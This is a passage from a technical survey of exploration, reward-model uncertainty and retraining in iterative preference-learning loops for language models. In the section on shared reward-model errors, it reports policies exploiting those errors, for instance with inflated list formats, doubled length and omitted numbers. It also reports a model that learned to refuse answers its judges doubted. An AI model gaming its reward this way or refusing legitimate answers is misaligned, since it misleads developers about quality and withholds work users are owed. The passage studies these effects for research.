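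They also say that SELM's correction works only for the usual KL penalty, which is true of the simple formula in log π but not of the idea behind it. The penalty is zero for the reference model itself, so max_π J is at least the average reward of the reference model's responses, whichever divergence the penalty uses. The difference between the two is therefore never negative, and is zero only if the reference model is already the best policy. With the subtraction, the bonus rewards moving away from the reference model under any of these penalties, but it still doesn't favour any particular direction.

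### GEB's condition and its repair

To say what a bonus ought to do, Li and colleagues propose a condition on how the bonus B changes with two probabilities:

∂²B / ∂π_s(y|x) ∂π(y|x) < 0

Here π_s stands for all the sampling the loop has done so far. The condition requires the bonus to push a response up more strongly, or down less strongly, if past sampling rarely produced it. Nobody can compute π_s for a language model, so the reference model takes its place.

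SELM's implemented term passes this test. Suppose the policy gives a response a 1% chance. The derivative of the bonus with respect to that probability is −10 if the reference model gives the response 10%, and −1 if it gives 1%. The bonus pushes the probability down in both cases, but ten times as hard when the response is more familiar to the reference model. Li and colleagues criticize the earlier derivations, but they accept that SELM, XPO and VPO as implemented all fit their framework. (They print the SELM and XPO term without its minus sign, which is correct for a loss but not for a bonus.)

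GEB, their general exploratory bonus, puts a term that depends on the reference model into the reward, to offset the pull of the penalty. After simplification the bonus is

B = β · E[u · f′(u) − f(u)], averaged over the reference model's responses

where f defines the divergence and u is a function of the policy's probability. Any u that falls as the probability rises and stays above a certain minimum meets the condition. Under the usual KL penalty, B is just the average of u, apart from constants. The choice of u matters a great deal for long responses. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. This is how strongly each version pushes down log π for a sampled response, before scaling:

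| Bonus under the usual KL penalty | Push | Push at π = 0.5 | Push at π = 10⁻³⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log π (SELM and XPO) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −π | π | 0.5 | 10⁻³⁰ |
| 1/π | 1/π | 2 | 10³⁰ |
| arctanh(1 − π) | 1/(2 − π) | 0.67 | 0.5 |

For ordinary responses, the arctanh version is almost exactly SELM's bonus at half strength. The −π version would have no effect, and the 1/π version would overwhelm the loss. But Li and colleagues got stable results with both, so their experiments probably adjust the probability for response length, though their formulas do not include this adjustment.

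Using the reference model in place of a record of past sampling is a bigger weakness. Suppose a style of answer had a 0.1% chance under the starting model but makes up half of the policy's output by the third round and has thousands of labels. With a fixed reference, the bonus still treats it as unfamiliar. If the loop replaces the reference every round, as SELM does, an answer that the policy tried in the first round and then abandoned soon counts as new again. With a cumulative count, both answers would be familiar. The condition also doesn't depend on labels, so the bonus doesn't shrink as the reward estimate improves.

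### What did GEB achieve?

Li and colleagues ran three rounds on two models, with a fixed 8-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller. On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, the same reward model judged the trained policy against the starting model. These are the win rates under the usual KL penalty, with the standard deviation over five runs:

| Method | Mistral | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 77.49% ± 1.32 | 72.89% ± 0.86 |
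| GEB, −π | 80.60% ± 0.96 | 73.90% ± 1.10 |
| GEB, 1/π | 79.69% ± 1.10 | 74.36% ± 0.92 |
| GEB, arctanh(1 − π) | 79.60% ± 1.01 | 74.55% ± 1.02 |

The gains are between 1 and 3 points. Across both models and three penalties, 13 of the 18 comparisons with DPO had a p-value below 0.05, apparently without correction for the number of tests. The comparison with SELM, XPO and VPO is closer and uses single runs. The best GEB version led the best of those three methods by 1.3 points on Mistral and 0.8 points on Llama-3. On AlpacaEval 2.0, DPO scored 25.72%, and the three GEB versions scored 28.27%, 26.10% and 24.90%.

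By the most direct measure, the GEB policies wrote less familiar responses. In the last round, they produced more responses to which the reference model gave a low probability. But the text was hardly more varied. Li and colleagues measured the share of distinct word sequences in the sampled responses. For four-word sequences, the share was 84.18% with DPO and between 84.20% and 84.48% with GEB. For two- and three-word sequences, the −π version of GEB had slightly less variety than DPO. GPT-4 rated GEB's responses about as coherent as DPO's, so the lower probabilities did not come from incoherent text.

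The bonus helped more where good answers were rare. Li and colleagues took a set of 17,000 mathematics problems and removed those that a 7-billion-parameter model solved within two attempts, which left about 12,000. A checker decided which answers were correct, and each training pair contained one correct and one wrong answer. The table gives the share of test problems that the trained model solved at least once in 16 attempts:

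| Test | DPO | GEB versions |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.80% | 92.80% to 93.00% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.78% | 64.59% to 65.78% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.23% | 28.23% to 29.48% |

The paper reports a gain of more than 6% on the two harder tests, but the −π version gained only 5.0 points on AIME 2025. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the gains there amount to one and a half or two problems, and the paper gives no error range. Allowing 16 attempts also favours a model that varies its answers, and there are no results for a single attempt. Still, exploration ought to matter most in this situation.

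The same effect is clearer in a toy problem with 1,000 possible actions, where the starting policy almost never takes the best one. Over 5,000 training steps, DPO settled on an inferior action, while all three GEB versions found the best. With only 1,000 actions, probability taken from common actions can reach the rare ones, but this is much less certain with text.

### Unfamiliar comparisons can still teach little

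Because the loop learns from comparisons, the second response in each pair matters as well as the unfamiliar one. XPO draws this second response from a fixed policy. Xie and colleagues explain that if the current policy generates both responses, the loop may fail to explore when β is small, even if the reference model covers the good responses well. Labels on such pairs don't show how either response compares with a third.

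A fixed opponent has its own drawback: labels become nearly unanimous once the policy is much better than the opponent. Suppose two responses have rewards 5 and 6 points above a typical reference response, so they beat it 99.3% and 99.8% of the time. Telling those rates apart with reasonable confidence takes about 2,000 comparisons for each response. Comparing the two responses directly takes only about 15 comparisons, because the better one wins 73% of the time.

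This cost appears in XPO's guarantee. Let R be the largest possible total reward, T the number of comparisons and C the coverability, a measure of how different the candidate policies are. If each candidate always writes a different one of 1,000 responses, C is 1,000. Leaving out logarithms and a factor for the size of the rewards, the best policy found falls short of the optimum by at most about

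e^(2R) · √(C/T)

C doesn't depend on how well the reference model covers the good responses, which improves on earlier guarantees. But to keep the bound constant, the number of comparisons T must grow as e^(4R), so raising R from 1 to 5 multiplies T by almost 9 million. The guarantee also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the objective. Xie and colleagues expect this to become harder as β shrinks, which is when exploration is most needed.

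Xie and colleagues call the exponential factor an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model. Chen and others designed POPO in 2025 to avoid it, by being optimistic about the chance of winning a comparison instead of the reward. As Li and colleagues describe it, POPO's extra term is the average over reference responses of

σ(−β · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)])

Training that raises this term lowers the probability of those responses, as in SELM, but the term can never exceed 1, whereas −log π has no upper limit. (Li and colleagues also present POPO as a case of GEB, but the u they print reverses the sign and, for the usual small values of β, does not meet their own condition.) Optimism about winning makes sense because a one-point error in the reward hardly changes the chance of beating a weak opponent. The error matters again against a strong opponent, so the loop can keep improving only if the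 opponents improve too.

### Choosing both sides of the comparison

In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyse exploration against an opponent that changes between rounds. In each round of their first algorithm, the current policy writes one response and the previous policy writes the other. The algorithm then refits the reward to all the labels and computes an uncertainty for every possible pair of responses. This uncertainty measures how far two reward functions can disagree about the difference between the responses, relative to how much they disagree about past comparisons. The bonus for a response is its average uncertainty against the current policy's responses. The next policy maximises the reward plus the bonus, minus the penalty.

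In the next round, the labeller compares responses from that new policy with responses from the policy against which the algorithm measured the uncertainty. These are the kind of pairs that received the bonus, so labelling them reduces the uncertainty. COPO's analysis lacks this link between the bonus and the labelled pairs.

The penalty also makes the best policy change smoothly with the reward, so the loss from a small error in the reward is proportional to the square of that error. If the errors shrink as 1/√t, their squares shrink as 1/t. Over 10,000 rounds, the errors add up to about 200, but their squares add up to only about 10. This is why Wu and colleagues can prove, for a class of divergences, that total regret grows roughly logarithmically with the number of rounds, T. Their bound is also proportional to 1/β, so it loosens as the penalty weakens. It assumes rewards between 0 and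 1, which hides the exponential increase in regret that comes with a large reward range.

Calculating the uncertainty takes a lot of computation, so the second algorithm replaces it with a sampling rule and doesn't measure novelty. Under the usual KL penalty, the rule sometimes draws both responses from the current policy, but at least half of the time it draws one from a version of the policy tilted towards high estimated rewards and the other from a version tilted towards low ones. With enough data, the resulting policy's shortfall shrinks as 1/T.

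Wu and colleagues tested both algorithms in simulations with ten possible actions and a linear reward. The second did better than the first, but greedy sampling, which follows the estimated reward without a bonus, was competitive. They attribute greedy sampling's performance to the penalty, which leaves the policy random enough to keep trying different actions.

That randomness runs out when β is small. Xie and colleagues prove it with an example that has only two responses, the better of which the reference model rarely gives. With constant probability, online DPO stays at least 1/8 short of the best possible value for

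T = ½ · exp(1/(8β))

comparisons. For β = 0.01 that is about 134,000 comparisons, and for β = 0.005 it is about 36 billion.

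## Should an uncertain reward be raised or lowered?

An exploration bonus raises the estimated reward of responses about which little is known, which is a form of optimism. Pessimism lowers the estimated reward of the same responses, because an uncertain score may be an overestimate, and policy training moves towards overestimates. Suppose five reward models score two responses to one prompt:

| Response | Five scores | Average | Highest | Lowest |
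|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, −1 | 1.4 | 2 | −1 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |

An optimist who goes by the highest score chooses A, and a pessimist who goes by the lowest chooses B. The better choice depends on whether a labeller will judge the response. If so, A is more useful. Either the four high scores are right and the loop has found a better answer, or the low score is right and the label helps to correct the other four models. B is the better choice if the response goes straight to a user without a label, because any mistake in A's score would remain and training would keep pushing the policy towards responses like A.

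A loop can therefore use an optimistic reward when it collects labels and a pessimistic one when it produces answers that people will rely on. One way is to train two policies on the same comparisons, an optimistic one that writes responses for labelling and a pessimistic one for release. This roughly doubles the compute needed for policy training. Keeping a single policy takes less compute. The loop trains it on an average or cautious reward, and uses the uncertainty only to decide which of its responses to label. But the loop can then label only responses from that policy.

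Asghari and colleagues used an ordinary reward estimate for training and an uncertainty estimate for choosing comparisons. The policy drew each token at random from the five most probable when they collected labels, but always wrote the most probable token when they measured its performance.

### Ensembles and epistemic neural networks

Both approaches need an estimate of how uncertain each reward is. This estimate most commonly comes from an ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. The models should give similar scores where the labels determine the score, and may differ elsewhere.

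There are three common ways to turn the group's scores into one reward. We can take the average, take the lowest score (worst-case scoring), or subtract λ times the variance from the average (variance-penalised scoring). A's five scores have an average of 1.4 and a variance of 1.8, so its variance-penalised reward with λ = 0.5 is 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5. Any λ above about 0.22 puts A below B.

The Bradley-Terry formula does not fix the overall level of a model's scores, so two models can make identical predictions but still appear to disagree. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) prevents this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which keeps every model's scores centred near zero.

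Training several full reward models takes a lot of compute. Some methods use less by attaching many small networks to one shared language model or by training several sets of LoRA parameters. Dropout, which also uses less, switches off random units in a single network and measures how much the reward varies. A Bayesian linear head applies the elliptical bonus formula to the language model's internal vectors.

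*RewardUQ* (2026) compared these four methods on three preference datasets and found that none was best overall. The linear head ranked highest in most settings, but the small networks did better on UltraFeedback. Both of these methods keep the language model frozen, and both did considerably better when that model had already been trained as a reward model. Gains shrank as models got larger, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. All the tests used fixed benchmark data, so they don't show how reliable the estimates remain while a policy is training against them.

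An epistemic neural network generalises the ensemble. It takes an extra input z, called the epistemic index, and returns a reward r(x, y, z). Each value of z gives one reward function that is plausible given the labels so far, and the variation across values of z represents epistemic uncertainty. In the simplest version, z is the index of an ensemble member.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used ten small networks on top of a frozen language model, and penalised each network for moving away from its own random starting parameters so that the ten would not become identical. In Asghari and colleagues' later system, each of the hundred ensemble members combines a frozen random network with a trainable one. The frozen networks make the members differ on unfamiliar responses, and the trainable networks learn from labels to cancel those differences.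 These additional networks increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

### A formula for both directions

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive optimism and pessimism from the same expression. They treat the reward of a response as a random variable r, and ask which single number should replace it in the usual objective with a KL penalty. There are two answers:

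optimistic reward = β · log E[exp(r/β)]

pessimistic reward = −β · log E[exp(−r/β)]

The optimistic version follows from the formula for the best policy, which multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β). If r is uncertain, that factor can be averaged over the plausible rewards. The optimistic reward is the single value of r that makes the factor equal to this average.

For the pessimistic version, imagine an adversary who can replace the believed distribution of rewards, p, with a worse one, Q, at a cost of β · KL(Q ‖ p). The pessimistic reward is the lowest value the adversary can achieve for

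E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p)

The adversary's best choice is Q(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β)/C, where C is the average of exp(−r/β) under p. With this Q, the penalty β · KL(Q ‖ p) equals −E_Q[r] − β log C. Adding the expected reward E_Q[r] leaves −β log C, which is the pessimistic formula.

If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, both formulas become very simple. The average of exp(r/β) involves the exponent

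−(r − μ)²/(2σ²) + r/β

Completing the square turns this into

−(r − μ − σ²/β)²/(2σ²) + μ/β + σ²/(2β²)

The first term describes another normal distribution, which integrates to 1 after the usual scaling. The average is therefore exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β gives the optimistic reward, and replacing β with −β gives the pessimistic one:

μ + σ²/(2β) and μ − σ²/(2β)

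With σ = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the shift is 0.09/0.2 = 0.45, so a response with an average score of 1 counts as 1.45 to an optimist and 0.55 to a pessimist. The effect on the policy is much larger, because the policy divides the reward by β and exponentiates it. Compared with a response whose reward is certain to be 1, optimism multiplies the uncertain response's probability relative to the reference model by exp(4.5), or about 90, and pessimism divides it by the same factor. Halving β to 0.05 raises the factor to about 66 million.

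The pessimistic formula includes the three ensemble rules as special cases. It approaches the average score when β is very large and the lowest score when β is close to zero. For normally distributed uncertainty, it matches variance-penalised scoring with λ = 1/(2β), so in theory λ needs no separate tuning. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for pessimism and the KL penalty for simplicity, but note that the two can differ.

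An ensemble's scores may be far from normal, however. These are the results for response A, with four scores of 2 and one of −1, at β = 0.1:

| Method | Pessimistic reward | Optimistic reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact formula | −0.84 | 1.98 |
| Normal approximation | −7.6 | 10.4 |

The exact formula gives a reward between the ensemble's lowest and highest scores, while the normal approximation can give one far outside that range. Hahami and colleagues point out this problem for the pessimistic case, but still recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles because it is hard to infer a distribution's shape from a few scores.

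Even the variance is hard to estimate from a few scores. With five models, the estimate's typical relative error is √(2/4), or about 71%. A true shift of 0.45 could easily be estimated as 0.13 or 0.77, which would change the policy factor from 90 to about 4 or 2,200. With a hundred models, the error falls to about 14%.

Whether to raise or lower an uncertain reward depends on which derivation one accepts. A developer who wants the highest expected reward after the KL penalty would do neither, because that objective is linear in r and only the mean μ matters. The optimistic version also adds the same bonus whether or not anyone will judge the response, so it doesn't account for the value of a label. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, so their paper doesn't test the recommended λ.

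### Low counts, disagreement and noisy labels

A reward can seem uncertain because few similar responses have come up in the loop, because reward models score the response differently, or because labellers disagree with each other. Only the first two reasons can justify collecting more labels.

An ensemble can separate disagreement between models from noise in the labels. Let p be the probability that one member gives to the first response winning a comparison, and let p̄ be the average over members. The variance of the label then splits into two parts:

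p̄(1 − p̄) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

The first part is label noise, and the second is disagreement between the models. If every model predicts 50%, the split is 0.25 = 0.25 + 0. If half of them predict 10% and the other half 90%, the split is 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, but a label would be informative only when the models disagree.

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested whether their ten networks captured this distinction. The ensemble predicted labels on single comparisons about as well as an ordinary reward model, but it was much better at predicting several labels jointly. Joint predictions test the distinction because they depend on how much one label should change the prediction of the next. If labellers really are split evenly, the first label doesn't help predict the second, but it helps a lot if the true probability is either 10% or 90%.

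Counts measure something else again, and the three signals can conflict:

| Comparison | Similar labelled responses | Disagreement between models | Label noise | Would a label help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two familiar styles that people like equally | Many | Low | High | No |
| Familiar answers that differ in one detail, which the models weigh differently | Many | High | Low | Yes |
| A sound answer and one in a new format that every model overrates | Few | Low | Low | Yes |
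| A sound answer and incoherent text that every model rates correctly | Few | Low | Low | No |

A count bonus misses the second case, and a search for disagreement misses the third. The last two cases give identical signals, so only labels can tell them apart. A count-based loop will waste some labels on incoherent text to discover that its models are wrong about the new format.

### Reward models that share errors

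Eisenstein and colleagues found many examples of the third case. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. These reward models had very similar accuracy on ordinary test data, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time. Their rankings also agreed less as policy training changed the responses.

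This suggests that ensembles should help, and they did when Eisenstein and colleagues tested 3-billion-parameter reward models on Reddit summaries. They used each model or ensemble to pick summaries by best-of-n sampling, and a larger reward model trained on the same data compared those summaries with the starting policy's. Summaries picked by a single model won 85.3% of comparisons on average. Ensembles of five models won 87.3% when the models shared their pretraining and 90% when their pretraining differed. The rule for combining scores mattered less than the ensemble's diversity. Taking the average was usually the best rule or close to it, and taking the lowest score was generally worse than the alternatives, so pessimism added little to averaging.

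The policy still learned to exploit errors that the whole ensemble shared. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data used a list format, compared with roughly 50% of the policy's answers after training against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes. All the models in each ensemble scored these changes highly, so penalising disagreement would not have helped.

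A short calculation shows how misleading agreement can be. Suppose each of K reward models has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. Then

expected variance between models = (1 − ρ)σ²

variance of the average's error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/K

Disagreement measures only the part of the error that the models do not share. If σ = 1, ρ = 0.8 and K = 5, the standard deviation across the models' scores is typically about 0.45, but the error in their average has a standard deviation of 0.92. Using 100 models instead of five reduces the standard deviation of that error only to 0.90.

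Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the problem gets worse as the policy moves away from the training data. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from any labelled example, where all the models may extrapolate in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that epistemic neural networks may have this weakness too. The risk seems particularly high when every small network uses the same language model's internal vectors.

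Using models from different developers doesn't solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using the average judgement of four models from different families, including the model itself. The reward was smoother than with a single judge, and accuracy rose at first, but with longer training accuracy fell while the average reward kept rising. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites evidence that models from different developers make increasingly similar mistakes, and found that if a group of judges shared a doubt about a kind of answer, the trained model learned to refuse to give it. Both papers used language models as judges, but reward models fitted to comparisons have the same problem.

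### Rewarding answers that are rare but confident

Some methods combine a reward for rarity with a penalty for uncertainty. Du, Huang and Li do this in test-time reinforcement learning, where a model trains on questions that have no answer key. Test-time methods usually have the model answer each question many times and treat the most common answer as correct. If that answer is wrong, training reinforces the mistake.

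The method in Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, instead gives some reward to less common answers. If an answer appears n times in M attempts, its exploration bonus is

(1 − n/M)(1 − u)

where u is the average entropy of the tokens in those attempts. Entropy is low when the model gives most of the probability to a single next token and high when it spreads the probability over many. An answer that appears twice in 16 attempts has a rarity factor of 1 − 2/16 = 0.875. With u = 0.3, its bonus is 0.875 × 0.7 ≈ 0.61, and with u = 0.9, it is 0.875 × 0.1 ≈ 0.09.

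The full reward adds this bonus, multiplied by a coefficient α between 0 and 1, to a base reward proportional to n/u. These are the rewards for a question with three different answers, before the method discards very unlikely ones:

| Answer | n | u | Base reward | Bonus | Total with α = 0.5 | Total with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Second | 2 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
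| Third | 4 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

With α = 1, the rare but high-confidence second answer gets the same reward as the first, which is five times as common. Majority voting would have given the second answer no reward.

Compared with majority voting, the method raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 39.6% to 42.2% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 46.6% to 48.6% for one with 1.7 billion. (These averages come from the individual benchmark scores. The averages printed in the paper are all two points higher.) The method differs from majority voting in its base reward, its bonus and its discarding of unlikely answers, so the comparison does not measure the effect of the bonus alone.

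The rule doesn't apply directly to a preference loop because it uses no learned reward model, and u measures the policy's uncertainty about its next word, not uncertainty about the answer's quality. A false claim that the model has memorised can have very low entropy. The count n also resets with each new set of attempts, like Tuyls and colleagues' novelty score. The printed formula doesn't keep u below 1, so the bonus can become negative when the model is very unsure.

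Replacing u with disagreement between reward models would adapt the rule to a preference loop, but its effect would depend on where the loop used it. Used as a training reward, the rule would favour unfamiliar responses on which the models agree, which is where Eisenstein and colleagues found shared errors. But the rule could be useful for choosing which responses to label, because it would send those same responses to a labeller.

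### Lowering rewards on novel states in robotics

Robots also reach situations not covered by their reward models' training data, and *ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) handles these with pure pessimism. Its reward model learns from videos of experts doing a task. Given images of the start, the present and the goal, it predicts the mean and variance of a normal distribution over how much of the task is complete. The robot's reward at each step is the increase in predicted progress, apart from a discount factor.

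The reward model trains on two losses. One fits its predictions to the expert videos. The other, the push-back loss, applies to states the robot reaches itself and pulls each prediction towards a distribution with a mean of zero and a large standard deviation S. This loss contains the term m²/(2S²), where m is the predicted mean, so it pulls hardest on confident predictions of high progress.

If the robot moves from a familiar state with predicted progress of 0.5 to a novel one where push-back has lowered the prediction to 0.1, its reward is −0.4, ignoring the discount. This penalty discourages the robot from exploiting a state that only looks like success, but it equally discourages a new and better way of doing the task. The push-back loss also applies to all of the robot's own states, including good ones. As the robot starts to behave like the expert, the two losses pull the predictions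 for similar states in opposite directions.

The whole system forgot less and learned faster than the main alternatives on robot benchmarks, although it also uses several other techniques to prevent forgetting. The approach makes sense when no labels will arrive for the novel states. A preference loop can instead get a label for an unfamiliar response, so it needs to lower the score only until that label arrives.

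### Choosing which comparisons to label

In their 2024 experiments, Dwaracherla and colleagues used uncertainty to choose comparisons while updating the reward model continually. The language model, Gemini Nano, did not change. Their best method, double Thompson sampling, works as follows:

1. Gemini Nano writes 100 responses to each of 32 prompts.
2. For each prompt, the method picks one of the ten reward networks at random and selects the response it scores highest.
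3. It picks another network at random and selects that network's favourite. If this is the same response, it tries again up to 30 times, then picks a response at random.
4. A simulated labeller compares the two responses, and the reward model trains on random batches from the 3,200 most recent comparisons.

If seven networks rank response A first and three rank response B first, the loop will almost certainly compare A with B. This is a form of optimism, because a response can be selected if just one network ranks it first. A response that every network rates poorly can be selected only by the random choice in step 3, even if their ratings differ.

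They compared this with infomax, which chooses the pair whose predicted preference varies most between networks. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind. They suggest that it keeps using labels on questions that don't help find the best response, such as which of two bad answers is worse. Boltzmann exploration, which favours responses with high scores, was the best method without an uncertainty estimate, but it also did worse than double Thompson sampling.

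One prompt shows how uncertainty helped. The simulated labeller preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. Double Thompson sampling at times predicted a figure below 50%, but the upper end of its confidence interval stayed above 50%, and its prediction eventually settled above 50% too. The prediction from Boltzmann exploration ended up below 50% and did not recover.

Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 comparisons to match the performance that random selection reached with 30,000. The system answered by best-of-n sampling with n = 100, so this result applies to the reward model, not to a policy trained against it. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) then used Thompson sampling in a loop that also updated the policy, and reported needing fewer labels than existing methods.

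The 2026 system of Asghari and colleagues uses infomax to choose pairs from 16 responses by the current policy, instead of 100 by a fixed model. This may make infomax less wasteful, because bad answers should become rarer as the policy improves. Infomax also measures variation in the predicted preference rather than the reward, so it tends to avoid comparisons with an obvious winner. If the reward gap could be anywhere from −1 to 1, the predicted preference ranges from 27% to 73%, but if the gap could be anywhere from 4 to 6, the preference ranges only from 98.2% to 99.8%.

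In each update, the main reward estimate changes first, and the hundred trainable networks then take their own steps while the shared language model stays frozen. To update the policy, the loop raises or lowers the log-probability of a response y, compared with another response y′, in proportion to

P(y preferred to y′) − 1/2 + ε

If the reward model gives y a 70% chance of winning, the update pushes y up with a strength of 0.2 + ε and y′ down with a strength of 0.2 − ε, where ε is a small positive number called an affirmative nudge. Without ε, performance rose and then collapsed. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent parameters.

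Besides the labelled pair, the policy also trains on the responses that the main reward estimate scores highest and lowest out of the 16. Overestimates are most likely among the highest scores, so lowering the scores of uncertain responses might help here, but none of the four arrangements that Asghari and colleagues compared does this. Their large savings in labels show that uncertainty is useful for choosing comparisons, but leave open whether it should also affect training.

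In the 2024 experiments, as in the later ones, a fixed model supplied the labels and evaluated the results. It was a reward model based on Gemini Pro and trained on human comparisons, and it matched people's choices about 75% of the time on held-out helpfulness data. The labels were deliberately noisy. When the model labelled the same pair twice, the two labels agreed only 62% of the time on average, as one would expect if about three-quarters of labellers preferred one response.

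According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gleave and Irving found in an earlier test, in 2022, that choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement was no better than choosing them at random. They suspected that their reward models were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. That can't be the whole explanation, because Dwaracherla and colleagues also built all ten of their networks on one pretrained model and still needed about 90% fewer labels. Their networks varied in other ways and chose from 100 responses to each prompt, which made it easier to find responses they disagreed on.

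## What should be kept when the reward model is retrained?

By its fourth round, a training loop has its newest labels, three older batches of labels, three older reward models, a trained policy and a record of which responses it has explored. Keeping all of this saves work but can preserve old mistakes. What to keep depends mainly on whether people still prefer the same answers.

### Repeated retraining in practice

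RLHF was already a cycle when Christiano and others presented it in 2017. Each round began with new comparisons of the agent's recent behaviour, according to *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025). Anthropic repeated the cycle with a language model in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022) because, according to Wolf and colleagues, its reward models were unreliable on high-scoring responses, for which it had few labels. Each round restarted the policy from the supervised model, which had learned to imitate example answers but had no preference training. Meta's Llama 2 chat models, released in 2023, also went through several rounds.

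Recent recipes vary widely in how much they rely on new labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026) needs none, because an existing open reward model scores all of the policy's responses. At the other extreme, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators compare responses by how engaging they are, so the system is optimized for engagement more than for accuracy or usefulness.

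Each new reward model trains on all the labels collected so far. This is how often four successive reward models agreed with the annotators on batches from late 2024:

| Newest batch in the training data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
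| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the September model lost about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing on a batch dated less than a month later. Adding the new batch to the training data restored accuracy on that batch, and accuracy on the older batches stayed about the same or rose slightly. Nie and colleagues credit this to labelling guidelines that hardly changed. The batches differed in both prompts and responses, and the paper doesn't separate the two effects.

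Old prompts lost value too. Nie and colleagues trained two policies from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest model's conversations and one on prompts from earlier versions. In a test on real users, the policy trained on recent prompts did 10.6% better on a measure of how much active users engaged and 1.6% better on a measure of how many users engaged. A prompt in this system includes the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies, so in a chat product, updating the model causes some of the prompt shift.

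### Pooling labels and restarting the policy

Nie and colleagues changed many things between versions, so their results can't show which choices mattered most. Wolf and colleagues compared the choices directly in the four-round loop described earlier, which adds 1,000 labelled pairs per round. They varied three things:

| What the loop carries forward | Options |
|---|---|
| Labels | The latest round's; all rounds' pooled; a sample from all rounds, no larger than one round's |
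| Reward models | The latest; the average of all rounds' scores; the lowest of those scores; one model with averaged parameters |
| Policy | Continue from the latest; restart from the supervised model; start from a mixture of the latest policy and its own starting point |

They ran each version with eight random seeds, except the one with the latest labels, the latest reward model and a restarted policy, which they had the resources to run with only four. Every 300 training steps, they measured the gold score on 2,000 instructions that neither model had trained on.

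Pooling all the labels and restarting the policy worked best. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the supervised model passed about 200. By the fourth round, restarted policies kept a positive gold score even at that divergence, whichever labels the reward model had trained on. Pooling helped most clearly at divergences between 50 and 200.

Much of that advantage probably came from having more labels. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons and the others had 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that reward models were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, although their models and data were different. The age of the labels made little difference when Wolf and colleagues kept the total at 1,000, since sampling from all rounds gave only slightly better results than using the latest 1,000.

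Pooling also helps when policy training restarts. The new policy's responses start out like those in the first batch, then move towards the styles in later ones. A reward model trained only on the latest batch has learned from responses the previous policy wrote at the end of its training, which may be quite different from what the new policy writes at the start.

Combining old reward models helped less. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging their scores or their parameters was no better overall than using only the latest model. With 160 million parameters, using the average or the lowest of the models' scores came close to the result from pooled labels by the fourth round.

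Continuing from the latest policy was the worst choice. Policies that overoptimised early were hard to recover. After they overoptimised again in round two, their average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. Restarted policies, with labels sampled the same way, improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the difference partly to long training, which makes a policy less random and leaves it few alternatives to try. Starting from a mixture gave steady improvement but did not recover the runs that had overoptimised most.

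Restarting the policy probably matters most when it moves far between reward-model updates, so some loops may not need to restart. Wolf and colleagues trained the policy for 6,000 steps between updates with a KL penalty of only β = 0.0001, so it could move far before new labels corrected the scores. Asghari and colleagues kept the same policy throughout but updated the reward model after every 64 choices.

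Restarting also throws away useful training. Nie and colleagues start each version from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, but keep some of the policy's progress by training each version partly on high-scoring answers that several existing models wrote to recent user messages. One version overfitted its reward model, and later versions recovered. Starting from the same base may have helped, although Nie and colleagues credit stricter limits on optimisation and did not test restarts separately.

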